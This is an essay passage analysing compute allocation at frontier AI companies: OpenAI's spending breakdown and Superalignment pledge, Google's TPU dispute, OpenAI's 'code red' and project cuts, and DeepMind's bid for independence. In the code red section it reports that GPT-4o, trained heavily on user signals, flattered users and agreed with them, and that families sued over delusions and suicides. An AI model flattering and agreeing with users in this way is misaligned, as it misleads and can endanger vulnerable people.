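If the company instead keeps research at 20 units, it loses 9.8 in total value, or about 2.4 percent. The loss is small because the extra research offsets two thirds of the value lost in serving customers.

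Buying more chips helps research only a little. Under the rule in this example, research gets one seventeenth of the company's computing power, so the company would need 340 units in total for research to get back to its original 20.

The 2.4 percent loss also depends on the company's own estimates, which are probably least reliable for long-horizon research. If research is worth about one and a half times the company's estimate, holding it at 20 units is already better than following the rule, and if it is worth twice the estimate, 20 units is exactly the right amount. An error that large is plausible because the value of research is much harder to measure than sales.

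The formulas also assume that a company can take compute away and give it back without loss, but some of the projects Google paused in 2024 never restarted. A surge in demand may last only a few months, and a research team that breaks up in that time is hard to rebuild. A reserved share, meaning a fixed part of the company's compute that is promised to research, protects against this and saves some of the time people would otherwise spend lobbying for chips.

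However, a reserve can protect weak research as easily as good research, and it sacrifices more value as the business grows. If serving's value doubled again, to 80√y, holding research at 20 units would reduce total value by 5.7 percent. A company would be wise to review the reserve's size at fixed dates, and less often than it reviews its other allocations. If it reconsiders the size whenever customers want more chips, the reserve will give research little protection.

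### How much goes to each use

The most detailed public breakdown for a frontier company covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI based it on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shared with investors. The reported costs were $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for serving and $1 billion for research compute, the last being one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent about $2 billion on research compute in 2024. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which directly produced the models OpenAI released or announced, such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o.

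| Use of compute at OpenAI, 2024 | Estimated spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and other research and development | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Final training runs | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

These numbers are rough. The investors' documents dated from September 2024 and included a forecast for the last quarter, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes "training" from "research". The serving figure probably also leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. But the final training runs are such a small part of the total that the main finding would hold even if the numbers were far off. Chen likewise said on Core Memory that exploration took more compute than training the finished model.

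Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that this was also true at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings disclosed their R&D compute spending. They estimated how much computation each released model required and converted it into dollars using typical chip prices and efficiency. Final training runs took 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million, compared with 9.6 percent of OpenAI's $5 billion. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without one family of video models, for which the estimate is uncertain. Spending also overstates how much computation experiments use, because chips sit idle more often between short tests than during one long run.

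The $4.5 billion covers everything except final training runs and serving, so long-horizon research was only part of this two thirds of OpenAI's compute. A company preparing its next model trains smaller versions to see which choices work, produces artificial training data and trains some models that it never releases. Much of this work is due within a few months. An experiment on a new way for machines to learn would fall into the same category, and no public figure separates the two. The figures therefore cannot settle the disagreement between Chen and the employees who said that experimental work had lost resources.

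More recent figures are less detailed. Epoch AI put OpenAI's research and development compute at a projected $9 billion for 2025, up from about $5 billion. It also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. Research and development would then make up a little over half of compute spending in 2025, compared with nearly three quarters in 2024, even though its own budget nearly doubled. The $9 billion and $17 billion figures come from separate estimates, so the fall in share may not be real, but one would expect such a fall at a company whose products were growing quickly.

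Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing provides firmer totals. Its compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue rose from $1.163 billion to $16.286 billion, so these costs fell from about twice revenue to 55 percent of it. These totals do not show how much went to research. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic also left out how many tokens (the small pieces of text by which it bills customers) its models process and what each costs, which would have helped outsiders estimate the compute used to serve customers. They want the regulator to require such figures from every frontier developer, much as oil companies must report what they produce and what a barrel costs them.

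### OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI publicly promised to reserve a share of its computing power for a new team called Superalignment, which would work out how to control AI systems more capable than all of humanity. The share was "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, an OpenAI researcher.

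*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to that share. It got a much smaller amount through the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute, but leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. In a report summarised by OODA Loop, a member of the team also said that leaders often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute.

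In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five sources said the shortage of compute grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then had to take him back. Sutskever did not return to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. But another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. A reserve that needs an influential defender in every round of budgeting is much weaker than the one at Ciba Vision, where the older business could not take back the new units' money.

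Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week as Sutskever. He wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for some time and had "finally reached a breaking point". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In a closing message, which Goldman (2024) quotes, he told OpenAI's employees he was counting on them to change the company's culture. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups.

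Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They emphasized testing models under development more than theories about controlling future ones. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about the 20 percent pledge, but it said in a later letter that it had always meant the pledge for safety work across the company, not for a single team, and that it was still upholding the commitment.

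No outsider can check this, because OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources said the team did not know whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or very little until the last. The promise also referred to the compute OpenAI had already secured in July 2023, so it would shrink as a share of the company's compute as the company grew. If OpenAI had 100 units a year then and 500 later, a promise of 20 units a year would fall to 4 percent of its compute, and a promise of 5 units would fall to 1 percent.

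OpenAI's leadership may have had good reasons for some refusals, such as doubts about particular projects or a belief that tests on current models would teach it more about safety. But a company promises a reserved share so that a team does not have to win such arguments every quarter, and OpenAI put this team through the same quarterly budget and request process as everyone else. If it wanted to fund safety work wherever that seemed most useful, it could have said so in July 2023 and publicly reported the computing hours it used, so that the team's members at least knew what they were joining.

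### Google's dispute over its own chips

Google designs its own TPU chips but still does not have enough of them. Gemini, Search and other research need them, and Google Cloud also provides them to outside customers. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Bloomberg that three parties inside Google want every TPU. Some of the outside customers compete directly with Google, including Anthropic, which trains and runs Claude partly on TPUs and has repeatedly expanded its supply.

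Google Cloud has a strong claim on Google's computing power because its customers have already signed contracts. In the spring of 2026 it had more than $460 billion of contracted work still to deliver, nearly double the previous quarter's figure. ARPU's *Who Gets the TPU?* reports that Pichai told investors the division's revenue "would have been higher if we were able to meet the demand".

When Koray Kavukcuoglu took over Google DeepMind in August 2026, Cai reported for Reuters, citing one unnamed source, that senior leaders at Google Cloud expected his appointment to ease tensions with the laboratory over TPUs. Current and former employees had told Bloomberg in May that researchers sometimes felt they were losing chips to paying customers. The existence of a dispute is therefore fairly well supported, but it is less clear which side has been winning.

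In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, the industry analysts Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) are sure that Google Cloud has won, and they think Google has given up its chance of leading in AI for the sake of cloud revenue. They estimate that Google is selling Anthropic more than 20 percent of all the TPUs it ships between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027, in addition to those it rents out. They compare about $12 billion a year of Gemini revenue with almost $200 billion from outside customers. But the first figure is an estimate for mid-2026 and the second is a forecast for the end of 2027, and direct sales of Gemini leave out much of the model's value to Search. Two months before Google released Gemini 4 Argon, they also gave it no chance of matching the best models again.

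Google, however, told Bloomberg that it balances customers' needs with long-term investment in research, and Pichai has said that leaders make sure Google DeepMind can build cutting-edge models "because it's a foundation for everything we do". If he is right, Gemini's supply of computing power is fairly secure, and the shortage mainly affects research outside Gemini.

Dai's experience fits this. In the summer of 2025 he photographed a board game and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor its rivals could tell. He wanted to build a model that understood images better, concluded that he could not get enough compute for it at Google, and left to found a company. Several other founders of AI companies told Bloomberg similar stories. They benefit from presenting their companies as better places to do research, but Dai's account of how people now choose their projects is specific and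 plausible.

Gemini has had shortages too. Two of Cai's sources said that coding, where Google had fallen behind its rivals, got too few resources because computing capacity was limited and the project's many leaders disagreed with one another. Google declined to comment. If the sources are right, the shortage came partly from choices within the Gemini project, and taking chips back from Google Cloud would not have corrected those choices.

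Whether cloud sales leave DeepMind with less computing power depends on what limits the supply of TPUs. If the limit were money, Anthropic's payments would help Google build more chips, and research might even get more computing power. If the limit is factories, memory or electricity, each TPU that goes to a customer is one that DeepMind cannot use. Pichai has described supply as the constraint, which makes the second case more likely for now. That may change as Google builds more data centres.

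Contract terms also matter, because a company that rents out its chips may later want them back. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, rents computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month while training its own next model. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026). SpaceX can therefore earn money from capacity it does not need yet and reclaim it for research later. Kan and colleagues say Google has instead committed its chips under long contracts, with no prospect of returning them to DeepMind.

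Customers have good reason to want the longer kind of contract. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that suppliers which are also competitors could "prioritize their own compute needs". A customer that depends on the chips to run its business will probably pay more for a contract that the supplier cannot cancel at short notice. Google may be earning a better price by giving up that right, but its researchers then have to wait for new chips if they need more than Google expected.

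## Release deadlines and long research projects at OpenAI

Research at a company such as OpenAI usually reaches people through the next model, so a new idea's prospects depend partly on whether it is ready in time to go into that model. In an interview that Kantrowitz published as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman described how the company builds a model. It first trains a base model on a very large amount of data, a stage called pre-training. It then trains the model to solve problems through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. A last round of training adjusts the model's behaviour and makes it easier to use.

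An idea for the last round of training can go into almost every release, while an idea for pre-training has to wait for the next base model. A new basic design doesn't fit into this process, because its inventors would have to train a separate model from scratch. A manager who must deliver a better model in three months will probably staff the last round first.

Methods that often fail several times before they work do especially badly under such a schedule. Suppose a method takes three months to try and each attempt has a 20 percent chance of working. Over two years, the team has an 83 percent chance of at least one success, but it also has an 80 percent chance of reaching its first quarterly review without one.

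Some slow research can continue alongside frequent releases. Brockman said that a base model code-named Spud combined about two years of research. But that work could accumulate because it all fitted the design OpenAI was already using.

### How urgency changes the value of a long project

Suppose a company can use the same people and chips for a product improvement or for a research project. The improvement is worth 1 now. The project has a 50 percent chance of producing something worth 5 in five years, and otherwise produces nothing, so its average payoff is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. Because the company has to wait, it discounts that payoff, reducing it by a fixed rate for each year of delay. At a yearly rate r,

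value today = 2.5 / (1 + r)⁵

| Chance of success | Discount rate | Value of research today | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1.55 | Research |
| 50% | 25% | 0.82 | Product |
| 30% | 10% | 0.93 | Product |

At a rate of 10 percent, the research is worth 1.5 times as much as the product improvement. The two are worth the same at just over 20 percent, and at 25 percent the research is worth less. A higher rate can therefore lead the company to abandon the research even if nothing about the research has changed.

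Strong competition can raise a company's discount rate to 25 percent. Suppose a company that normally discounts at 10 percent comes to believe it has a 12 percent chance each year of falling too far behind to use the result. Its chance of lasting all five years is then about 53 percent, and the value of the research falls from 1.55 to 0.82.

In the last row of the table, the company's leaders are in no hurry, but they think the project has a 30 percent chance of success instead of 50. They also choose the product. An outsider who sees only the decision cannot tell whether the leaders were impatient or doubted the project would succeed, which is the main difficulty in judging what happened at OpenAI.

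The example treats the two choices as independent, although a better model now may also speed up later research. In a spring 2026 interview, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (transcribed by The Transcript Desk), Jakub Pachocki said that a research organisation normally tries not to focus too much on a model's immediate quality. He thought this was changing because models were doing so much of the research. If he is right, the product improvement is worth more than 1.

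A release may be worth less if rivals soon match it. Mark Chen told Core Memory that a company can always release a small update that puts it ahead for a few weeks or months. He did not consider that a sustainable way to do research, because finding the next major approach would matter much more. The interview came out on December 1, 2025, the day Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff to prioritize improving ChatGPT.

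### The code red of December 2025

In 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, an internal order to move people and resources to one urgent product problem. He asked for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), and Anthropic had moved slightly ahead among corporate customers. Google had declared its own code red three years earlier, when ChatGPT appeared.

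Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that side projects such as the video generator Sora were to pause for eight weeks. The article, which Low (2025) reprinted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, traces the order to a years-long disagreement. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, and Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, wanted more resources for ChatGPT. Researchers had focused more on advanced methods that might lead to AGI but did less to improve the ordinary chatbot. An OpenAI spokeswoman denied that the two aims conflicted, saying the company planned to distribute the benefits of AGI through widespread use of AI tools.

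OpenAI had reason to worry because it had signed deals for up to $1.4 trillion of data centres, chips and other infrastructure, and the Journal's reporters thought it might struggle to survive financially if it kept losing ground. A company in that position can rationally use a much higher discount rate than it did a year earlier.

The deadline also affected work that was nearly finished. Some employees asked for more time to improve the next model, GPT-5.2, and executives overruled them. This is good evidence that executives could put the schedule ahead of the technical staff's judgment, but the employees were asking to delay a product rather than to spend five years on a new method.

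Altman's first priority was to make "better use of user signals", such as people's choices between two answers. OpenAI had trained an earlier model, GPT-4o, heavily on these signals. People who worked on it told the Journal that early versions improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena. The training also greatly increased daily use of ChatGPT.

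Some staff had warned that relying too much on such signals could make a model unsafe. GPT-4o became the default in May 2024, and by the following spring OpenAI faced a crisis over the model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Families later sued, blaming the model for delusions and suicides. OpenAI said it was still unclear how much of the harm AI had caused. The company could see the rise in use on a daily dashboard, but the problems took about a year to become obvious. A release schedule favours methods with quick, visible gains, even when they cause problems later.

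The code red moved resources to one product from nearly everything else, including other products. Altman delayed AI agents and advertising, and Fortune (2025) counted advertising among several major sources of revenue that OpenAI postponed. In *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says 'code red' will force the company to focus*, Nolan (2025) reported that Brad Lightcap, then the chief operating officer, called the order "a way of forcing company focus" and an ordinary business practice.

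A single eight-week pause does little harm to a five-year project. In the discounting example, it would reduce the project's value by about 1.5 percent at a rate of 10 percent. Repeated orders of this kind are a greater danger. OpenAI had declared a less severe "code orange" in October to speed up ChatGPT's growth, and in March 2026 it told staff to refocus again. A team that loses people or chips each time may never complete a long series of experiments.

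### The employees' account and Chen's reply

In February 2026 the Financial Times published the accounts of ten current and former OpenAI employees, which The Irish Times reprinted. They described the refused requests for computing credits, and people familiar with the matter said the teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected because their work seemed less relevant to ChatGPT. One person said other projects unrelated to language models had wound down over the previous year, which suggests the change began well before the code red.

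A former senior employee said the company was somewhat willing in theory to support other research, but resources for it were so hard to get that "you always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets". Another former employee said competition led companies to concentrate on what they knew best and expected to work, which is exploitation in March's sense.

Chen replied that long-term research still took most of OpenAI's compute and investment, with hundreds of bottom-up projects under way. He said that combining this research with real-world deployment also strengthened the science by speeding up feedback and learning and adding rigour. He added that OpenAI had never been more confident in its long-term research plan, which aims to create an automated researcher.

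Two months earlier, Chen had told Core Memory that his hardest decisions were telling teams that OpenAI could not fund their projects for now. He said the company could work on projects outside its core priorities, but they had to be "clearly number two". The former employee who felt like a second-class citizen was probably describing the effect of the same policy.

Good evidence supports his claim that deployment helps research, at least for language models. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI's models had the best results in programming competitions but had no exposure to the messy code that companies use. Around mid-2025, OpenAI set up a team to find these gaps and build training exercises that covered them. The team could hardly have found all of them without watching people work. But this kind of feedback mostly improves a model that people can already use. A new learning method that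 does not yet work has no users, so deployment can't help it in the same way.

Besides Tworek, the Financial Times named two people who had left over the shift in strategy. Andrea Vallone, who worked on the rules for how models should behave, had received an "impossible" mission to protect users who became attached to ChatGPT, according to two people familiar with her departure. Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested that the company was moving from impartial research toward work that promoted OpenAI. All three cases may involve commercial pressure, but only Tworek's directly concerned long-term research.

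### Tworek, Pachocki and continual learning

Tworek had already seen OpenAI support an unpopular idea. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* recounts that he ran the team behind o1 and o3, models that work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. Chen said the company had bet on reasoning more than two years before his December interview, when the usual training methods were working well and many people saw no need for another. ChatGPT was already a great success when OpenAI made this bet, but the company still funded the uncertain research. Reasoning could, however, build on the language models OpenAI already had.

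Tworek once expected that scaling up reinforcement learning would lead directly to AGI, but it proved less powerful than he had thought, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. He now considers continual learning one of the last important steps, and he also wants to explore new designs to replace the transformer.

His scientific argument starts with the difficulty models have in learning from failure. A person who fails at a task can learn from it and try a different approach the next day, but a model has no very good way to "update its beliefs and its internal knowledge based on failure", he said in an interview quoted by The Decoder. It can do very well on the kinds of problem it was trained on and still get stuck on a new kind.

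Pachocki agrees that continual learning is the goal, but he thinks OpenAI is already working toward it. He told The Transcript Desk's interviewer that he was "a little confused" by the movement to pursue it separately. Language models can already learn in context, meaning they adapt to instructions and examples in their input text. He thinks this ability is why the GPT models were exciting from the start, and that reinforcement learning teaches models to use it more efficiently. He expects further progress from both larger training runs and new ideas.

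A coding assistant illustrates the difference between the two positions. If an engineer gives it a list of its earlier mistakes, it can avoid them while it works. This is learning in context, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the assistant may repeat the mistakes in a new session without the list. Tworek wants failure to change the model itself. Pachocki's approach could still succeed if models become good enough at storing and using notes about their experience, so whether they need anything more is an open scientific question.

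People close to Tworek said he ended up in a stand-off with Pachocki, who reportedly doubted his approach, after his requests were refused. Pachocki has since said that OpenAI sets aside a large part of its compute for the methods it thinks can improve general intelligence the most as they are scaled up, even when spreading the chips more widely would produce more small gains. To choose between methods, he asks whether researchers understand them, whether they will work at a larger scale and whether others can build on them.

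This is a reserved share, but it protects the main approach instead of the alternatives. Without it, hundreds of small requests could use up the chips needed for a large experiment. But it also puts an unproven method at a disadvantage, because a team can't get the compute without evidence that its method works at a larger scale, and producing that evidence takes compute.

Tworek describes a problem wider than his disagreement with Pachocki. He told Core Memory that all the major AI companies are improving the same transformer technology and selling products that barely differ. He said they have to keep showing strength to hold their users and justify what they spend on chips. He also blamed rigid teams, which make it hard to work across departments, and very high pay, which makes researchers afraid to risk their jobs. The last point fits the lemonade-stand experiment, in which the threat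 of termination discouraged exploration. Tworek had just left after losing an argument over resources, so he was not a neutral source.

### The project cuts and departures of 2026

In March 2026 Simo told employees that the company would focus on coding tools and business customers. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said, as quoted by The Decoder. *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* (Arámburo, 2026) reports that Altman and Chen were choosing which areas to reduce. Because Chen took part, product executives did not simply impose the decision on the research division.

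Later that month OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app and would not offer video generation in ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported that the company also gave up handling purchases for shoppers and would help them browse instead. Sora went viral after its launch in September 2025, but its use had levelled off by the end of that year.

Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI made this choice because Sora's models belonged to "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series, and the company did not have enough compute even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that could do difficult work. OpenAI kept image generation because the version in ChatGPT used the GPT design. Research on Sora continued, but for robotics. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models,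 Brockman answered "absolutely, yes", and said a company had to make a bet.

Most of the side projects were not long-term research. Built In's *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'* lists a browser, shopping, a jobs platform and a talk show. The analyst Evans (2026), in *22 March 2026*, saw these projects as experiments to find a more durable business than selling models that customers could easily replace with a rival's. Closing some of them could free up chips and staff for research. The cuts therefore show that OpenAI was narrowing its work, but they are weak evidence that products were crowding out research.

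Two of the changes affected exploratory work. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), a Chinese overview of the departures, reports that OpenAI for Science, a team of about ten people, moved into the group behind the coding tool Codex, and that its research app, Prism, stopped being a separate product. Bill Peebles, who had led the work on Sora, also left. In his farewell message, he warned against attending only to what seems most important and said that a research laboratory needs varied exploration to do well in the long run.

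智东西 counted at least 11 departures of senior executives and project leaders between April and the middle of July. They had different jobs and different reasons for leaving, and some worked on business software or data centres. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported that Simo, who had done much to move the company toward products, went on medical leave in April. She gave up her post in July.

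Safety staff also left, including Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, according to Financial Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. Achiam said he wanted to continue safety work outside the leading AI companies. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that in August, with a stock-market listing approaching, Brockman presented another round of executive changes as a shift in corporate focus. That round included the revenue organisation, so the number of departures is weak evidence of whether research or product work was losing out.

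### Product pressure or a scientific disagreement

In the discounting example, product pressure raises the discount rate, while scientific doubt lowers the estimated chance of success. Both seem to have affected OpenAI, probably to different degrees in different cases.

Scientific doubt is the better-supported explanation in the case of Tworek's own project. Pachocki's public account of continual learning agrees with what people familiar with the dispute told the Financial Times, and OpenAI had earlier backed Tworek's work on reasoning. Pachocki also said that most of the company's research had "increasingly decoupled" from its short-term product plans. He gave the example of coding, which had mattered more to the research organisation than to the product teams until the company changed its priorities.

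Product pressure better explains the refusals that other researchers described, because they came from several areas and a dispute over one method cannot account for them all. But a general belief in language models might also explain them. Brockman said OpenAI had "definitively answered" the question of how far text models could go, and that they would lead to AGI. Leaders who believe this have a scientific reason to refuse almost everything else, even without market pressure.

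OpenAI's records could help separate these explanations if the company compared similar requests for compute before, during and after the code red. If approvals fell in December and recovered once ChatGPT was in a stronger position, competition was probably the cause. If leaders refused the same kinds of project throughout, they probably doubted the science.

A better test would compare projects that Chen and Pachocki considered equally valuable and equally likely to succeed, but which would take different lengths of time. If the projects that could be ready for the next release received much more compute, the release schedule was affecting the choice. Reviewers would need to write down their estimates before they knew how much compute was available, since people can easily find scientific objections to a project they don't have enough compute to run.

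OpenAI's compute budget has grown fast, so if a lack of chips was the main obstacle, researchers outside language models should eventually have received more. Continued refusals would suggest either that leaders doubted the research or that customers and the main models had used the new capacity as well. This check can't distinguish between these explanations, so it works only alongside the other two checks.

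The Decoder reported that Tworek has since founded Core Automation to develop new learning methods. If the company succeeds, Pachocki was probably wrong about the science. But neither its success nor its failure would show whether OpenAI's leaders turned the idea down because they doubted it or because they were in a hurry.

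## A separate laboratory inside a product company: DeepMind, 2010 to 2023

OpenAI's researchers had to compete with ChatGPT partly because both shared a budget and answered to the same executives. From 2014 to 2023 Google tried a different arrangement with DeepMind, a London laboratory working toward AGI. Google owned and funded it, but DeepMind kept its own chief executive and site. The laboratory's website described it as "continuing to set our own research agenda", according to Techzine's *DeepMind becomes profitable by leveraging ties to Google*. It could also use Google's hardware, according to Sifted. A small applied group adapted some of the research for Google's services.

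This arrangement looks much like the separate unit that O'Reilly and Tushman recommend. But they also recommend that the unit's leaders work closely with the parent company's senior executives, and DeepMind's founders spent most of these years seeking more independence from Google.

### A company with no product

Demis Hassabis began his career designing video games and later completed a doctorate in neuroscience. He founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. When investors asked what the product was, Hassabis considered the question prosaic and answered, "the most important thing of all time". The founders had a ten-year plan to build an AI agent with the thinking power of a rodent, and they asked potential recruits whether they wanted to "build brains".

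For much of this time DeepMind had no revenue and relied on investors' money, including more than $2 million from Peter Thiel's firm in 2011 and about $8 million from Elon Musk in 2013. Its first breakthrough, which it did not try to sell, came in 2013 with Deep Q-Networks, a type of AI that learned to play Atari video games and beat people at some of them.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. It never disclosed the price, but three people familiar with the deal put it at about $650 million. The Times Magazine gave £400 million, roughly the same at the exchange rate then. The founders feared losing their independence but reasoned that Google's money would keep the laboratory alive and give it time for science. In a 2024 documentary, Hassabis said the sale had let them stay in London, "not deal with products, do pure research".

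### The applied group

After the sale, Hassabis set up a division to use DeepMind's research inside Google. One of its projects aimed to reduce the energy used to cool data centres, where fans, pumps and other equipment affect one another in complicated ways. Neural networks trained on past sensor readings predicted how changes in settings would affect energy use and recommended better settings. In 2016 DeepMind reported that the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent and all electricity used beyond the computing equipment by 15 percent. The division later helped extend the battery life of Android phones.

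Google already metered its electricity, so managers could see quickly whether the cooling system worked. Few other projects at the laboratory had such a clear result. The savings reduced Google's energy bill but brought in no new customers, and none of the applied work grew into a new business. When DeepMind's losses widened in 2018, a spokesperson pointed to the progress of the "DeepMind for Google" team, according to City AM's *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*. That was a reasonable defence of the applied group, but Google could learn little from it about the value of DeepMind's other work.

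### AlphaGo and AlphaFold

Much of DeepMind's best-known work was unrelated to Google's products. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, learned first from human games and then from many millions of games against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players, four games to one in Seoul.

Alphabet praised the result, but Hassabis had promised the winner $1 million without getting Google's approval. A person familiar with the company's finances said this troubled some of the finance staff, who had to scramble to send the money. The amount was trivial for Google, but the episode suggests how freely the laboratory acted. Some investors and researchers doubted that its work on games would ever pay off, and one person who had done business with DeepMind said it produced "exquisite toys".

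AlphaFold was a much better answer to that criticism. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what it does. Scientists had struggled for half a century to work out how the chain folds. Within five years, DeepMind developed a program that predicts the shape, and gave it to scientists for free. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared in a Nobel prize for this work in 2024 (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026).

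AlphaFold still isn't a significant source of Alphabet's revenue, so a product division would have had difficulty justifying it. It is therefore good evidence that a protected laboratory can do valuable work that a company organized around release dates would probably miss.

AlphaFold is weaker evidence about open-ended research in general. The project needed patience, but its managers did not have to judge progress by instinct. Biologists had already worked out the shapes of many proteins by experiment, so DeepMind's team could measure its progress by checking predictions against known answers. A team looking for a completely new way for machines to learn has no such answers to check against.

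The research led to one new company, Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to develop drugs. Kahn (2021) reported its launch in *DeepMind spins out new Alphabet company focused on drug discovery*. Hassabis led it as well as DeepMind. Four years later it was still preparing its first candidates for clinical trials, which is normal because drug development is slow. Alphabet made it a separate company because the work did not fit any Google product, so DeepMind could continue as a laboratory without becoming a drug developer.

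### The trading project

DeepMind also explored making money much more directly, through financial trading. In December 2015 a team from BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, visited London to discuss using AI for trading. According to notes from the meeting, Hassabis compared DeepMind to the Apollo programme and said its mission was first to "solve" intelligence and then to solve everything else. One person familiar with the discussions said that talk of markets sounded "grubby" after that.

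The two sides nevertheless planned a joint project called DeepTick. DeepMind later decided to continue alone and assigned more than 20 researchers and engineers to the project under a product manager, Joe Fenton. One former employee said the AI sometimes outperformed the market in simulations. But Hassabis was more interested in other things, and the project "fizzled out". Four people said staff were surprised that he had not made it a priority. Google declined to discuss the project but said its teams constantly evaluate what to pursue.

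Hassabis may have been right to stop work on the trading program, and there is little evidence that Google lost revenue by giving a scientist too much freedom. A trading program can do well in a simulation because it is fitted to past prices, and then lose money in a live market. Former employees also said that the complexity of financial markets was difficult even for AI.

Still, a successful trading system could have given DeepMind income that did not depend on Google's goodwill, at a time when its founders badly wanted independence.

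### The attempt to leave Google

In 2015 Google reorganised under a new holding company, Alphabet, which could own other businesses alongside Google. Three people familiar with the effort said Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become one of those businesses. Google's self-driving car unit, now Waymo, soon became one.

Senior executives, including Ruth Porat, now Alphabet's president, opposed the idea. They argued that AI was too important to the company's strategy. They also pointed out that Waymo could expect many outside customers, while DeepMind had only Google.

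The second objection was strong because a standalone DeepMind would still have received all its income from Google, which could have cut a separate company's budget as easily as a division's. To become independent in practice, DeepMind needed a product to sell or another source of money.

DeepMind's founders also thought no single corporation should control technology as powerful as the AI they hoped to build. People familiar with the effort said Hassabis believed AI could be safe only in a laboratory free of Google's profit motive. Some who know him added that he considered himself the scientist best placed to develop it safely. In an interview for Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, his biographer Sebastian Mallaby described a "classic criticism" of Hassabis, that his wish to be the person who brings AI to the world is "messianic" and distorts DeepMind's mission.

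According to Mallaby's 2026 book, *The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded the technology investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion toward taking DeepMind out of Google, and lawyers and bankers spent three years trying to get Google to agree. At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, Hassabis and other leaders told staff that they planned to break away.

Hoffman's pledge of a billion dollars would have funded DeepMind for about 13 months. It was worth roughly £780 million at 2019 exchange rates, and DeepMind spent £717 million that year. The founders would then have needed to find more investors or to start selling something, as OpenAI did in 2020.

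DeepMind's founders did not want one corporation to control decisions about its research and its uses, so in talks with Google they tried several legal forms. One was a structure that nonprofit groups use, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Another was a partial spin-out, as Singh (2021) reported in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*. Neither succeeded. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort was over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

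Accounts differ on how close the campaign came to succeeding. People who described it to reporters in 2025 said Alphabet's executives had told Hassabis that a spin-off was out of the question. Mallaby describes years of serious effort, with outside money and professional advisers, and the Wall Street Journal also reported long negotiations. Both versions can be true if Google refused a complete break in 2015 but remained willing to discuss weaker forms of autonomy.

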